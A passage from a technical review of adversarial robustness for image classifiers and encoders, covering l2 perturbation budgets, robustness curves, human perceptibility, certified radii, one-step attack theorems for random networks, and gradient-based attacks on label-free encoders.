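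McNeal and Ratan Murty do not say whether they standardised their images before attacking them. If they did, and applied ε = 5 to the standardised values, the budget was about 1.1 on the table's scale. Their conversion of 3/255 to "approximately 5" is for unstandardised values.

The distance between images with different labels limits how large a sensible budget can be. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) measured this distance in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. Among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the closest pair with different labels was 3.61 apart in l2 distance. Among 10,000 German traffic signs, also 32×32 colour images, the closest such pair was 0.90 apart. At ε = 0.5, the standard CIFAR-10 budget, the balls around those two signs overlap. Any label a classifier gives a point in the overlap is wrong for one of the signs, so no classifier can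 be fully robust on that dataset at this budget.

These distances can show that a budget is too large, but not that it is small enough, because a perturbation can change an image's meaning without turning it into another image from the dataset. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of removing a few important edges, which requires only a small l2 perturbation.

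### Why one budget is not enough

A test at a single ε measures robustness only at that budget. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed reporting a curve that gives, for each ε, the share of inputs the classifier gets wrong under some perturbation of length at most ε. MadryLab, the MIT group behind the robustness library, published enough figures to draw such curves for four CIFAR-10 classifiers that differ only in their training budget. The table gives the percentage of images each classifier labeled correctly under a 100-step l2 attack.

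| Training ε | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3 | 7.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.25 | 92.8 | 81.2 | 62.1 | 20.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 90.8 | 82.3 | 70.1 | 40.2 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 81.6 | 75.5 | 68.6 | 52.6 | 18.1 |

The ranking of two models can depend on the l2 budget used to test them. At a test budget of ε = 0.25, the model trained at 0.25 beats the one trained at 1 by almost six points. It loses by more than six points at ε = 0.5 and by 32 at ε = 1.

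Risse and colleagues found the same with different training methods. Of four robust training methods, adversarial training had the lowest error under an l∞ limit of 1/255 (38%) but the highest under a limit of 8/255 (92%). They also proved that for any two finite, non-overlapping sets of budgets, there are data and a pair of classifiers such that one classifier has lower error at every budget in the first set and the other has lower error at every budget in the second. Of 22 recent conference papers they checked, 12 gave results for only one budget.

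A curve of robust accuracy against ε can also expose a faulty attack. With a large enough budget, an attacker can replace the image altogether, so robust accuracy that stays high as ε grows points to a problem with the attack. Cinà and colleagues criticise success rates reported at a single budget for hiding such failures.

Plotting the curve of harm against ε takes little compute for a one-step attack, because the gradient at x does not depend on ε. One backward pass gives the direction for every budget, and each further point takes one forward pass. The worst-case harm cannot decrease as ε grows, because a larger ball contains every smaller one. If the one-step attack does less harm at ε = 1 than at ε = 0.5, it has missed the worst case at ε = 1, since the shorter perturbation was still allowed.

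### The random control

A perturbation of length ε could do harm because of its direction or just its size. To tell which, the researcher needs to add a random perturbation of the same length to the same input. One way is to draw each entry from a normal distribution, rescale the perturbation to length ε, clip it the same way as the attack, and then rescale it again to match the attack's length. McNeal and Ratan Murty instead shuffled the attack's own noise, which keeps its length and the sizes of its entries but destroys the pattern. At ε = 5, the shuffled noise had little or no effect on the predicted brain responses, while the attack could push a prediction well outside its normal range.

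To first order, a random perturbation typically achieves 1/√d of the gain from a gradient step of the same l2 norm, where d is the input dimension. This ratio is about 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image, 1/388 for a 224×224 image, and 1/5 for an input with 25 values. A small gap between gradient and random perturbations is therefore normal for an encoder with low-dimensional inputs. For a photograph, it would suggest that ε is so large that almost any change does damage, or that the gradient doesn't point in an especially damaging direction.

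The random-noise control matters most when budgets differ between models, because larger perturbations might have more effect whatever their direction. When McNeal and Ratan Murty raised ε until each model's response changed by the same amount, the adversarially trained models needed much larger perturbations, and those perturbations also worked better on other models. Random noise of the same increased size had less effect, so size alone didn't explain the improvement.

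### Does l2 length track what people notice?

Researchers often justify a small ε by saying that nobody would notice the change. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 measured attacks by a norm of the pixel changes. About half of those 27 did so because earlier papers had.

People barely notice some changes that have a very large l2 norm. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives two 32×32 pictures, of a dog and a horse, that others had shifted and rotated slightly. The altered pictures look much like the originals but are at least 15.8 away in l2 distance, more than 30 times the leaderboard budget.

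The converse also fails, at least for large budgets. Sharif and colleagues made two sets of perturbed CIFAR-10 images, all at an l2 distance of 6 from the originals. They started one set from changes that preserved the image's local structure and the other from changes that damaged it. People named the object correctly in 93% of the original images, 89% of the first set and 57% of the second. Two perturbations of equal length can differ greatly in how much they confuse people. But a length of 6 is 12 times the leaderboard budget, and Sharif and colleagues accept that shorter perturbations may not be able to fool people.

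Sen and colleagues objected that naming objects in thumbnails is a poor test of whether people notice a change. They had people view three larger photographs (299×299) and strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just see it. Excluding inattentive participants left 42 people. On a photograph of a macaw, the median person noticed a PGD perturbation at a length of 4.1 on the 0-to-1 scale, but did not notice an even change to every pixel value until its length reached 17.3.

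No choice of p makes the lp norm a reliable measure of how visible a change is. In one experiment, 288 red values in a photograph of a cat were changed by equal amounts, either scattered at random or around the eyes. For a given change in brightness, the two patterns have the same lp norm for every p, yet people noticed the change around the eyes at a median of 37 brightness levels and the scattered one at 62.

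These thresholds are close to the budgets in use. The macaw figure corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 2.0/255. On a panda photograph, the median person noticed the sign attack at about 4/255 per value, which is the ImageNet leaderboard's limit. McNeal and Ratan Murty report from a pilot experiment that people could not detect noise at ε = 5, although that is 3.3/255, above the macaw figure, if they attacked unstandardised images. The tasks may explain this difference, since Sen's participants could step back and forth between the original and the altered image, which makes small changes easier to spot. The difference would also disappear if the ε = 5 budget applied to standardised images.

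Most defenders of lp budgets don't claim that these budgets model perception. Croce and colleagues require only that the correct label stays the same, and describe robustness to small lp perturbations as necessary but not sufficient. According to RobustBench's website, lp-robust networks are also useful for other purposes, including transfer learning and interpretability. Rony and colleagues concede that l2 length captures perceptual similarity imperfectly, but point out that engineers judge image compression by a closely related measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio. A higher ratio means the image is closer to the original. A perturbation of length ε = 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image gives a ratio of about 41 decibels, and the length of 6 in Sharif's study gives about 19.

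There is no agreed replacement for lp norms. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) found in a test with human viewers that image-quality scores are "a solid alternative". Sen and colleagues tested one such score, structural similarity, and found that it failed to predict when people notice a change. Of the measures they compared, the l3 norm predicted this best, but still with a lot of variation. The evidence supports using a small l2 budget to claim that the label has not changed, but claiming that nobody can see the perturbation requires a separate test with people.

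### Certified radii

If an attack fails at ε = 0.5, a better attack might still succeed. A certified radius for a given input is a length r with a proof that no perturbation shorter than r changes the classifier's predicted class. The proof covers every attack, including those not yet invented.

Randomised smoothing is a way to get such a radius for large networks. It turns an existing classifier into a new one, which adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the winning class has probability p > 1/2 under this noise. Moving the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the two clouds overlap heavily if δ is short compared with σ. The largest possible drop in p occurs if the class boundary is a flat surface perpendicular to δ. Even then, the class keeps a probability of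 at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This stays above 1/2, so the class still wins, as long as

$$\|\delta\|_2 < r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 0.25, a class that wins 90% of the time has a certified radius of 0.32, and one that wins 99% of the time has a radius of 0.58. The programmer can only estimate p from a finite sample, so they use a cautious lower estimate, and the certificate holds with a stated confidence such as 99.9%. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, and the original network, run once without noise, may still fail on perturbations well within the radius.

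The certified radius is a lower bound, and the shortest perturbation that succeeds may be much longer. Croce and colleagues note that certified methods often underestimate robustness considerably, especially if the network was not trained with certification in mind, so their leaderboards rely on attacks. Attacks, in turn, can overestimate robustness. If an input has a certified radius of 0.32 and a one-step attack on the same smoothed classifier first succeeds at 0.9, the shortest harmful perturbation has a length between 0.32 and 0.9. A stronger attack or a better proof can narrow this range. If an attack appears to succeed at 0.3, either the code has a bug or the estimate of p was too high, which is rare.

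## Proofs that one gradient step is enough in random networks

One gradient step comes close to the worst case when the gradient hardly changes within the budget. It is hard to prove that the gradient changes this little in a trained network, but easier in one with random weights, such as an untrained one. In *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) proved that a single step, short compared with the input, reverses the prediction in nearly all random networks with one hidden layer.

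### The model

The network takes an input x with d coordinates, has a hidden layer of k units and outputs one number:

$$f(x) = \frac{a_1\,\psi(w_1\cdot x) + a_2\,\psi(w_2\cdot x) + \dots + a_k\,\psi(w_k\cdot x)}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

Here ψ is the activation function, such as ReLU, and the sign of f(x) is the predicted class. Each weight vector w_ℓ, with ℓ running from 1 to k, has d independent, normally distributed entries with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so its length is about 1. Each a_ℓ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input x has length √d, so its coordinates have a root-mean-square value of 1. Each w_ℓ·x therefore follows the standard normal distribution for any d.

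The theorems apply to an input chosen before the network's random weights are drawn. They guarantee that the attack works at that input for most networks, so for most networks it works on most inputs, though not necessarily every input.

### The two theorems

The attacker adds δ = η∇f(x) to the input x, choosing the sign of η to push f(x) towards zero and past it. This is the one-step l2 attack on the output f, with budget ε = |η|·‖∇f(x)‖. Let γ be an acceptable probability of failure, such as 0.01.

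The first theorem covers smooth activations, meaning that neither ψ nor its derivative changes faster than some fixed rate. (A constant ψ doesn't count.) Suppose that

$$k \ge C_1\log^3(1/\gamma), \qquad d \ge C_2\log(k/\gamma)\,\log(1/\gamma).$$

Then with probability at least 1 − γ, a step with |η| = C₃√log(1/γ)/‖∇f(x)‖² flips the sign of f, and the step has length at most C₄√log(1/γ). The constants depend only on ψ. The second condition limits the width only loosely, since k can grow almost exponentially with d.

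The second theorem reaches the same conclusion for ReLU, with different constants, if

$$k \ge C_1\log^6(d)\,\log(1/\gamma), \qquad d \ge C_2\log^3(d)\,\log(1/\gamma), \qquad \frac{d}{\log d} \ge C_3\log^4(k)\,\log(1/\gamma).$$

The last condition allows widths up to roughly exp(d^0.24). The first version of the paper also required k to be at least of order d·log²(d), which excluded networks about as wide as their input. Bubeck and colleagues covered those networks in the published version.

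In both theorems, the bound on the step's length does not depend on d or k. The input has length √d, so the step is about 1/√d as long as the input, up to constants. That ratio is 10% for d = 100 and 1.8% for a CIFAR-10 image.

For an input of any other length, the corresponding distance is ‖x‖/√d, the root mean square of the input's coordinates. A photograph with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5 therefore has ‖x‖/√d = 0.5 at any resolution, which happens to equal the standard l2 budget for CIFAR-10.

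The constants can be large, however. For smooth activations the proof bounds the step's length by 64√log(1/γ)/c³, where c² is the average of ψ′ squared over standard normal inputs. A smoothed ReLU has c² of about 1/2, so with γ = 0.05 the bound is about 313, which is longer than the input unless d exceeds about 98,000. The theorems establish how the step's length scales with d, but its actual length has to be found by other means.

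### Why one step works

The proof rests on three facts about the random network.

1. **The output is of order 1.** It is a sum of k terms with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave a total of about √k. The factor 1/√k brings this down to about 1.
2. **The gradient's length is of order 1.** The gradient is (1/√k) Σ a_ℓ ψ′(w_ℓ·x) w_ℓ, a similar sum of vectors. The factor ψ′(w_ℓ·x) depends on w_ℓ, which complicates the argument, so Bubeck and colleagues remove the part of each w_ℓ that lies along x. What remains is independent of w_ℓ·x and has nearly the same length. For ReLU, about half the units are active and the gradient has length √½ ≈ 0.71.
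3. **The gradient barely changes over distances much shorter than √d.** Moving the input by δ changes each w_ℓ·x by only about ‖δ‖/√d.

For example, when d = 10,000, a move of length 3 changes a typical unit's input by 0.03, so a smooth ψ′ hardly changes. The derivative of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when a unit's input crosses zero, but a move of this length in a direction chosen independently of the weights takes only about 1% of the units across zero.

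An attacker uses the weights to choose δ, so the proof has to cover every δ in the ball at once. Bubeck and colleagues place a fine grid of points over the ball. The probability of a large gradient change at any one point is so small that its sum over all the points is also small. They then bound the change between neighbouring points. This step is harder for ReLU, because the gradient can jump over arbitrarily short distances. They show that at most 4d units switch on or off between neighbouring points, which is negligible when k is much larger than d, and they use a separate argument for narrower networks.

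Now suppose f(x) is positive, let g be the gradient at x, and let Δ be the largest change in the gradient anywhere within distance ε. A step of length ε against the gradient gives

$$f(x+\delta) \;\le\; f(x) - \varepsilon\,(\|g\| - \Delta).$$

With f(x) = 1, ‖g‖ = 0.7 and Δ = 0.1, a step of length 1.7 lowers the output by at least 1.02, which flips its sign.

The same three facts also show that the step is nearly the best one available. No perturbation of length ε can lower the output by more than ε(‖g‖ + Δ), so one step achieves at least (‖g‖ − Δ)/(‖g‖ + Δ) of the largest possible drop. This share is 75% in the example and approaches 100% as d and k grow. The argument also works for ReLU, unlike one that bounds the gradient's rate of change, because it needs only the gradient's total change to be small. However, the share can approach 100% slowly. For wide ReLU networks, one term in the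 proven bound on Δ shrinks like d^(−1/8), ignoring logarithms, so halving it takes 256 times as many input coordinates.

Bubeck and colleagues say their theorems confirm the hypothesis of Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear. In the ReLU case, the attacker can also flip the sign without the gradient at x, by stepping along Σ a_ℓ w_ℓ, which is the same for every input. The gradient includes only the active half of these terms, so it makes an angle of about 45 degrees with the shared direction, and a step along the shared direction has to be about 1.4 times as long as a gradient step.

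This shared direction helps explain a result in *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, which proves that a flat boundary can separate one-step perturbations by the labels of their inputs. In a random ReLU network, perturbations that lower the output and those that raise it have components of opposite sign along the shared direction.

### Many steps, deeper networks and other activations

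Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first theorem of this kind in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, but for an attack that takes many steps. They showed that in ReLU networks where each layer is far narrower than the one before, the gradient's norm stays above a positive constant throughout a ball around the input, with a radius of ‖x‖/√d times a logarithmic factor. An attacker who follows the gradient in small steps therefore keeps lowering the output until its sign flips. This argument doesn't justify a single straight step, because the gradient may change direction along the way, but Bubeck and colleagues later proved that its direction barely changes.

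Daniely and Schacham conjectured that the layers need not shrink. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proved this for any fixed number of layers and a wide range of widths, again with one step. The proof splits the network at its narrowest layers. A ball of inputs has few dimensions after passing through a narrow layer, so a grid over its image needs fewer points.

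The constant in Bartlett and colleagues' bound on the step grows exponentially with depth. Some limit on depth is unavoidable, because they also proved that a random ReLU network with at least d³ layers (a million when d = 100) usually computes a nearly constant function if the layers are wide enough. Every input then gets the same sign, so no step can flip it.

In *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, Montanari and Wu (2022) point out that this example is unusual because the network never predicts the other class. If a very deep network were adjusted to predict each class for a sizable share of inputs, adversarial examples would have to exist. But the output becomes a rougher function of the input as depth increases, so Montanari and Wu expect a single gradient step to be less likely to find them.

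Their own theorem removes the upper limit on width, which Bubeck and colleagues had left as an open problem. Extremely wide random networks matter for theory because they approach Gaussian processes, a standard model of learning, and the earlier width limits meant that such networks might still have been more robust. The theorem also allows nearly any continuous activation and any fixed depth.

Montanari and Wu instead use the fact that computing the gradient at x reveals only a few projections of the weights. The rest remain random, so they can work out the joint distribution of the output before and after the step. They show that the network is nearly linear along the gradient but do not show this for every direction, so their theorem does not establish that the step is close to the worst case.

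Image encoders are often convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that random convolutional networks have adversarial examples, but gave no way to find them. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that one gradient step finds them with probability at least 0.95, at a distance of order ‖x‖/√d for typical inputs. They observe that even a random linear classifier requires a perturbation of this order, so the scale is essentially the smallest possible. Their proof needs a smooth activation, and they only conjecture the result for ReLU.

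| Work | Random networks covered | Main condition on width | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth | Each layer far narrower than the last | Many small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | Two layers, smooth or ReLU | Less than exponential in d | One step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth | Narrowest layer exceeds a power of the logarithm of the widest | One step |
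| Montanari and Wu | Fixed depth, nearly any continuous activation | Widths grow with d, with no upper limit | One step |
| Daniely and Mehalel | Convolutional, smooth, fixed depth | Little or no growth from layer to layer | One step |

### How long the step has to be

Montanari and Wu's analysis gives actual step lengths as well as their scale. For a two-layer ReLU network and an input of length √d, their limit implies that a step of length ε flips the output's sign with the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −ε and ε. This probability is 68% for ε = 1, 95% for ε = 2 and 99.7% for ε = 3. These steps are far shorter than the length of 313 in the earlier proof.

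The same formula gives the probability that a step of at most 10% of the input's length is enough. The figures for small d are rough, because the formula is exact only in the limit of large d and k.

| Input dimension d | Input length √d | Flipped by a step of at most 10% of that length |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 38% |
| 50 | 7.1 | 52% |
| 100 | 10 | 68% |
| 500 | 22.4 | 97% |
| 3,072 | 55.4 | over 99.99% |

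Bubeck and colleagues tested their theorems by simulation. For each combination of d and k, they drew 100 random ReLU networks and 100 inputs per network, and searched for the smallest |η| at which a gradient step flipped the sign. With one hidden layer and both d and k above 50, they found such a step for all 10,000 samples. They also found one for every sample in networks with up to six hidden layers, but only at larger d and k.

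The 100% success rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search allowed |η| up to 20. With a gradient of length 0.71, the largest step has length 14, about twice the length of an input with d = 50, which is about 7. An input changed that much is not an adversarial example in any useful sense, and the success rate doesn't show how many flips needed such a large change.

The average step sizes are more informative. Both the smallest successful |η| and the gradient's length stayed roughly constant as d and k varied, including in the deeper networks. This suggests that the typical step length does not grow with d, even though the input's length grows as √d. It also agrees with the limit formula, which predicts an average length of about 0.8. However, a minority of inputs may need much longer steps, which an average would not show, so success rates at fixed fractions of the input's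 length would have been a better test.

### Trained weights

Nothing in a random network keeps its output far from zero, which is part of why a short step can flip its sign. Training pushes outputs away from zero on the training data. It also makes the weights depend on that data, which breaks the independence the proofs rely on. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

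The single-step theorem also holds for networks that training has barely changed. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) studies "lazy" training, in which a very wide network fits the data while each unit's weights stay close to their random starting values. It proves that one gradient step of order ‖x‖/√d still flips the prediction of a two-layer ReLU network if no unit's weight vector has moved by more than a constant divided by √k. The result holds simultaneously for every network within that distance of its starting weights, so it also applies to lazy networks that were trained adversarially.

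Wang and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten zeros and ones, at sizes from 25 to 784 pixels. Ordinary lazy training gave test errors below 1%, and the smallest one-step perturbation that flipped a prediction shrank roughly as 1/√d relative to the input. After lazy adversarial training, the networks withstood PGD perturbations of up to about 5‖x‖/√d, but their robust accuracy fell to zero just beyond that. At 784 pixels, this threshold is 18% of the input's length.

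The restriction to lazy training turned out to be essential. With 784 pixels and perturbations of 20% of the input's length, adversarial training produced networks that fully withstood PGD once the weight vectors were allowed to move slightly more than 25/√k from their starting values. For k = 1,000 this is 0.79, less than 3% of a weight vector's initial length. The theorem can therefore stop applying after even a small change in the weights, at least on a task this easy.

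There is some evidence beyond the lazy case, but it doesn't concern a single step. Daniely and Schacham trained networks with 100 neurons per hidden layer to tell even digits from odd ones, using inputs with an l2 norm of 28. Many steps of gradient descent found adversarial examples for most inputs at a distance of a few units. Montanari and Wu also describe a theorem by Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) about two-layer ReLU networks trained until they classify every training example correctly. These networks are not robust if the number of training examples is at most about √d, or 55 for CIFAR-10 images. Neither result covers networks trained adversarially without the lazy restriction, some of which resist one gradient step but not many steps.

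### Encoders with many outputs

All these theorems concern a network with one output, whereas an encoder produces a vector of n features. If each feature is a random ReLU network of the kind above, a step of length 1 along that feature's gradient changes it by about 0.71, which is its typical size. But the length of the whole feature vector is about √n times the size of a typical feature. If n is much smaller than d and k, the features' gradients are nearly perpendicular and equally long, so to first order no other step of that length moves the vector much further. A step that reverses one feature of a 100-feature encoder therefore changes the feature vector by only about 10% of its length.

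## Attacking an encoder that has no labels

A one-step attack on a classifier can follow the gradient of the classifier's loss, but an encoder such as CLIP's image encoder outputs only a vector. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) considers an attacker who downloads a public encoder and perturbs images without knowing what task others will use the encoder for. This attacker has to decide which changes to the vector count as harm. One natural choice, the distance the vector moves, has a gradient of exactly zero at the clean input.

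### Three objectives

Write f(x) for the encoder's output and J for its Jacobian at x, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input coordinate. By the chain rule, the gradient of any objective at x is

$$g = J^\top u,$$

where u is the gradient of the objective with respect to the output vector. The objective determines u, a direction in feature space, and backpropagation turns u into a direction in input space.

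An attacker with some labelled images can train a small classifier on the encoder's output and attack its loss. Then u depends on the features this classifier uses, so the perturbation may have little effect on a system that uses different features.

The attacker can also choose a target vector t and minimise the distance from the encoder's output to t. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) takes t from a chosen image and looks for a perturbation that brings the output within a small distance of t. With CLIP, t can also be the vector of a sentence. For the squared distance, u is proportional to t − f(x), which points from the clean vector to the target.

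The third objective is the distance from the clean vector, ‖f(x+δ) − f(x)‖², which needs neither a label nor a target. *PA-Attack* (2026) attacks the image encoders of vision-language models under an l∞ limit. It starts from a measure of this kind and adds a pull towards a dissimilar "prototype" vector to give the attack a more stable direction.

The best perturbation can be quite different for each of these objectives. For example, suppose an encoder has two inputs and two features, f(x) = (3x₁, x₂), and a classifier adds the first feature to twice the second. The table shows the best perturbation of length 1 for each objective, with the target far away in the direction of the second feature.

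| Objective | Perturbation | Distance the vector moves | Change in the classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's score | (0.83, 0.55) | 2.56 | 3.61 |
| Similarity to the target | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Distance from the clean vector | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |

The perturbation that moves the vector furthest differs from the one that most changes the classifier's score. McNeal and Ratan Murty derive the general relationship for a single output with gradient g. To first order, a step of length ε along g changes that output by ε‖g‖. The step of the same length that moves the output vector furthest changes it by ε‖g‖·|cos φ|, where φ is the angle between the two steps. In the example, |cos φ| is 0.83.

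### Why the gradient vanishes at the clean input

The gradient of the squared distance with respect to δ is

$$2\,J(x+\delta)^\top\big(f(x+\delta)-f(x)\big),$$

where J(x+δ) is the Jacobian at the perturbed input. At δ = 0 the difference in brackets is zero, so the gradient is zero for every encoder and every input. The clean input is the minimum of the objective, and a smooth function has no slope at its minimum. Cosine similarity to the clean vector has the same problem, because it is at its maximum there. Taking the square root of the squared distance does not help either. The unsquared distance has a sharp point at δ = 0, where the gradient is undefined.

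A program that runs the one-step attack on this objective therefore returns the original image, and the encoder appears perfectly robust. The remedy is a random start δ₀. The encoder's output then differs slightly from the clean vector, and the gradient is approximately 2JᵀJδ₀. (A random start is no cure if inactive ReLU units block the gradient, as can happen in autoencoders.)

The start should be short enough for the linear approximation to hold, but long enough that rounding doesn't remove it. On a CIFAR-10 image with values from 0 to 1, a start of length 10⁻⁶ changes a typical value by about 2 × 10⁻⁸. Single-precision numbers just above 0.5 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so rounding would remove most of the start. A start of length ε/100 avoids this at the usual budgets.

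The problem also disappears if the two vectors come from different encoders, as in Schlarmann and colleagues' fine-tuning of CLIP. After the first weight update, the new and original weights give the clean image different vectors, so the gradient there is no longer zero. However, the gradient depends on how the two encoders differ at that image, so it may not point in the most harmful direction. Unlike a one-step attack, a ten-step attack can correct for this.

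### The direction that moves the vector furthest

For a short perturbation, f(x+δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ. The attacker's problem is then to make ‖Jδ‖ as large as possible with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. A matrix stretches some directions more than others. The direction that J stretches most is its dominant singular vector v₁, and the factor by which it stretches that direction is its largest singular value σ₁. The solution is therefore

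$$\delta = \varepsilon\,v_1,$$

which moves the output vector by εσ₁. The perturbation −εv₁ moves it equally far in the opposite direction. On a real encoder the two can differ because of curvature, and checking both costs two forward passes.

Computing J in full takes a lot of time and memory. For an encoder with 768 outputs and a 224×224 colour image as input, J has 116 million entries, and backpropagation needs one backward pass for each output. The power method finds v₁ without computing J in full. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by JᵀJ, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats.

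The gradient of the squared distance at a small perturbation δ is about 2JᵀJδ, so each gradient evaluation is one round of the power method. The forward pass computes the change in the output, which is about Jδ, and the backward pass multiplies that change by Jᵀ. A one-step attack from a random start does one round and returns ε·g/‖g‖, where g is the gradient.

The gradient in each round multiplies the vector's component along each singular vector by the square of the corresponding singular value. Suppose an encoder has 1,000 inputs, one singular value of 3 and 999 singular values of 1. A random start has components of roughly equal size along all 1,000 singular vectors, and for simplicity we treat them as exactly equal. Apart from the rescaling, each round multiplies the component along the singular vector with value 3 by 9 and leaves the others unchanged.

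| Gradients computed | Dominant component relative to each other component | Angle to v₁ | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 88° | 1.00 |
| 1 | 9 | 74° | 1.26 |
| 2 | 81 | 21° | 2.82 |
| 3 | 729 | 2° | 3.00 |

The maximum stretch is 3, so one gradient achieves 42% of the largest possible movement and two achieve 94%. After one gradient, the dominant component is nine times as large as any other, but the 999 others together still make up most of the vector. If the dominant component happens to start at twice its typical size, the stretch after one gradient is 1.72, so an attacker can try several random starts and keep the best result.

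Encoders with fewer outputs than inputs are easier to attack this way. An encoder with 100 outputs has at most 100 nonzero singular values, and one multiplication by JᵀJ removes every component that does not affect the output. If the encoder in the example has one singular value of 3, 99 of 1 and 900 of 0, the stretch is 0.33 before any gradient and 2.14 after one.

One gradient is also enough if the nonzero singular values are all nearly equal, as in a random network with few outputs, because then no direction is much better than the one it gives. It is enough too if the largest singular value is far above the rest. For example, with 1,000 inputs, one singular value of 10 and 999 of 1, one gradient gives a stretch of 9.5 out of a possible 10. The hard cases are between these extremes, where the dominant direction is clearly better than the others but one gradient does not isolate it.

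### Virtual adversarial training

In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015), Takeru Miyato and colleagues used this idea to train a classifier partly on images without labels, by penalising it for changing its predictions when the input changes slightly. Their objective is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's class probabilities before and after the perturbation, which measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The divergence is never negative and is zero at the clean input, so its gradient there is zero, as it is for feature distance.

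The first term of the Taylor expansion that survives is quadratic:

$$D(\delta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta,$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The worst perturbation of length ε is then ε times the eigenvector of H with the largest eigenvalue. Miyato and colleagues find it with the power method. To multiply H by a random unit vector d, they compute the gradient of D at a tiny perturbation ξd and divide it by ξ, which works because the gradient at zero is zero. After one round, the perturbation is ε·g/‖g‖ with g taken at ξd instead of at the clean input.

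The longer paper, *Virtual Adversarial Training*, measures how much that one round adds by comparing the method with training on random perturbations, which amounts to the same procedure with no rounds. With labels for only 100 of the handwritten digits in the training set, test error was 6.81% with random perturbations and 1.36% with one round. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, it was 18.56% with random perturbations and 14.87% with one round.

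More rounds did not lower the test error of a larger CIFAR-10 network, which was 14.18% with one round, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. The divergence that the perturbations caused also stopped rising after the first round. Miyato and colleagues conclude that the largest eigenvalue must have been much larger than the second, and caution that one round may be too few for other datasets and models.

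There is a structural reason to expect fewer rounds for a classifier than for a general encoder. For class probabilities p, the matrix is

$$H = J^\top\big(\operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\big)J,$$

where J is the Jacobian of the class scores and diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. With ten classes, the matrix in brackets has at most nine nonzero eigenvalues, and therefore so does H. One multiplication leaves at most nine directions to choose between. An encoder with 768 outputs can leave 768, so a single round may isolate the dominant direction much less well.

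### Iterative attacks and singular vectors

Roth and colleagues proved that PGD can be exactly the same computation as the power method. Their theorem concerns adversarial training of ReLU networks and has three conditions:

- The whole ball of allowed perturbations lies inside one region where the network is linear.
- The attack objective is the distance between the clean and perturbed outputs, measured with an l1, l2 or l∞ norm. The limit on the perturbation uses one of the same three norms.
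- The step size α grows without limit.

Under these conditions, adversarial training is equivalent to adding a penalty on the largest stretch of the Jacobian at each training input. If both norms are l2, this stretch is σ₁.

When the step size is very large, PGD's projection leaves only the latest gradient direction, which is all the power method keeps. With ordinary step sizes, PGD also keeps part of its previous position, so it approaches v₁ more slowly. In the 1,000-input example, four PGD steps of length ε/4 from an equal-component start on the surface of the ball reach a stretch of 1.72, whereas three rounds of the power method reach 3.00.

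Roth and colleagues tested how far the connection holds in practice with a seven-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. For 200 randomly chosen test images and perturbed versions of them, they computed every singular value of the Jacobian of the network's second-to-last layer, so their measurements concern an encoder in the usual sense. Adversarial training reduced the singular values substantially, and so did directly penalising the largest one at each training image. Penalising the norms of the layers' weight matrices, which ignores the data, had almost no effect.

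They also measured the angles between perturbations from a ten-step attack and the singular vectors at several test images. The perturbations aligned strongly with the dominant singular vectors and less with lower-ranked ones. The singular vectors of a random network showed no such alignment.

In adversarially trained networks, the features changed almost linearly out to about the budget used in training. In ordinarily trained networks, the changes became nonlinear much sooner, and the largest singular value rose as the input moved away from the test image. For an ordinary encoder, the dominant singular vector at the clean input may therefore not be the worst direction at the edge of the ball, even if the attacker computes it exactly.

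Roth and colleagues use this to explain why training on one-step attacks does not protect a network against iterative ones. A one-step attack sends a direction u, determined by the loss, back through the network once. If u were the output direction in which v₁ moves the features, this single backward pass would give v₁ exactly. But the loss generally gives a different u, and finding the right one takes several forward and backward passes. In the 1,000-input example, a u with equal components along all the output directions gives a stretch of 1.04, less than the 1.26 from a full round.

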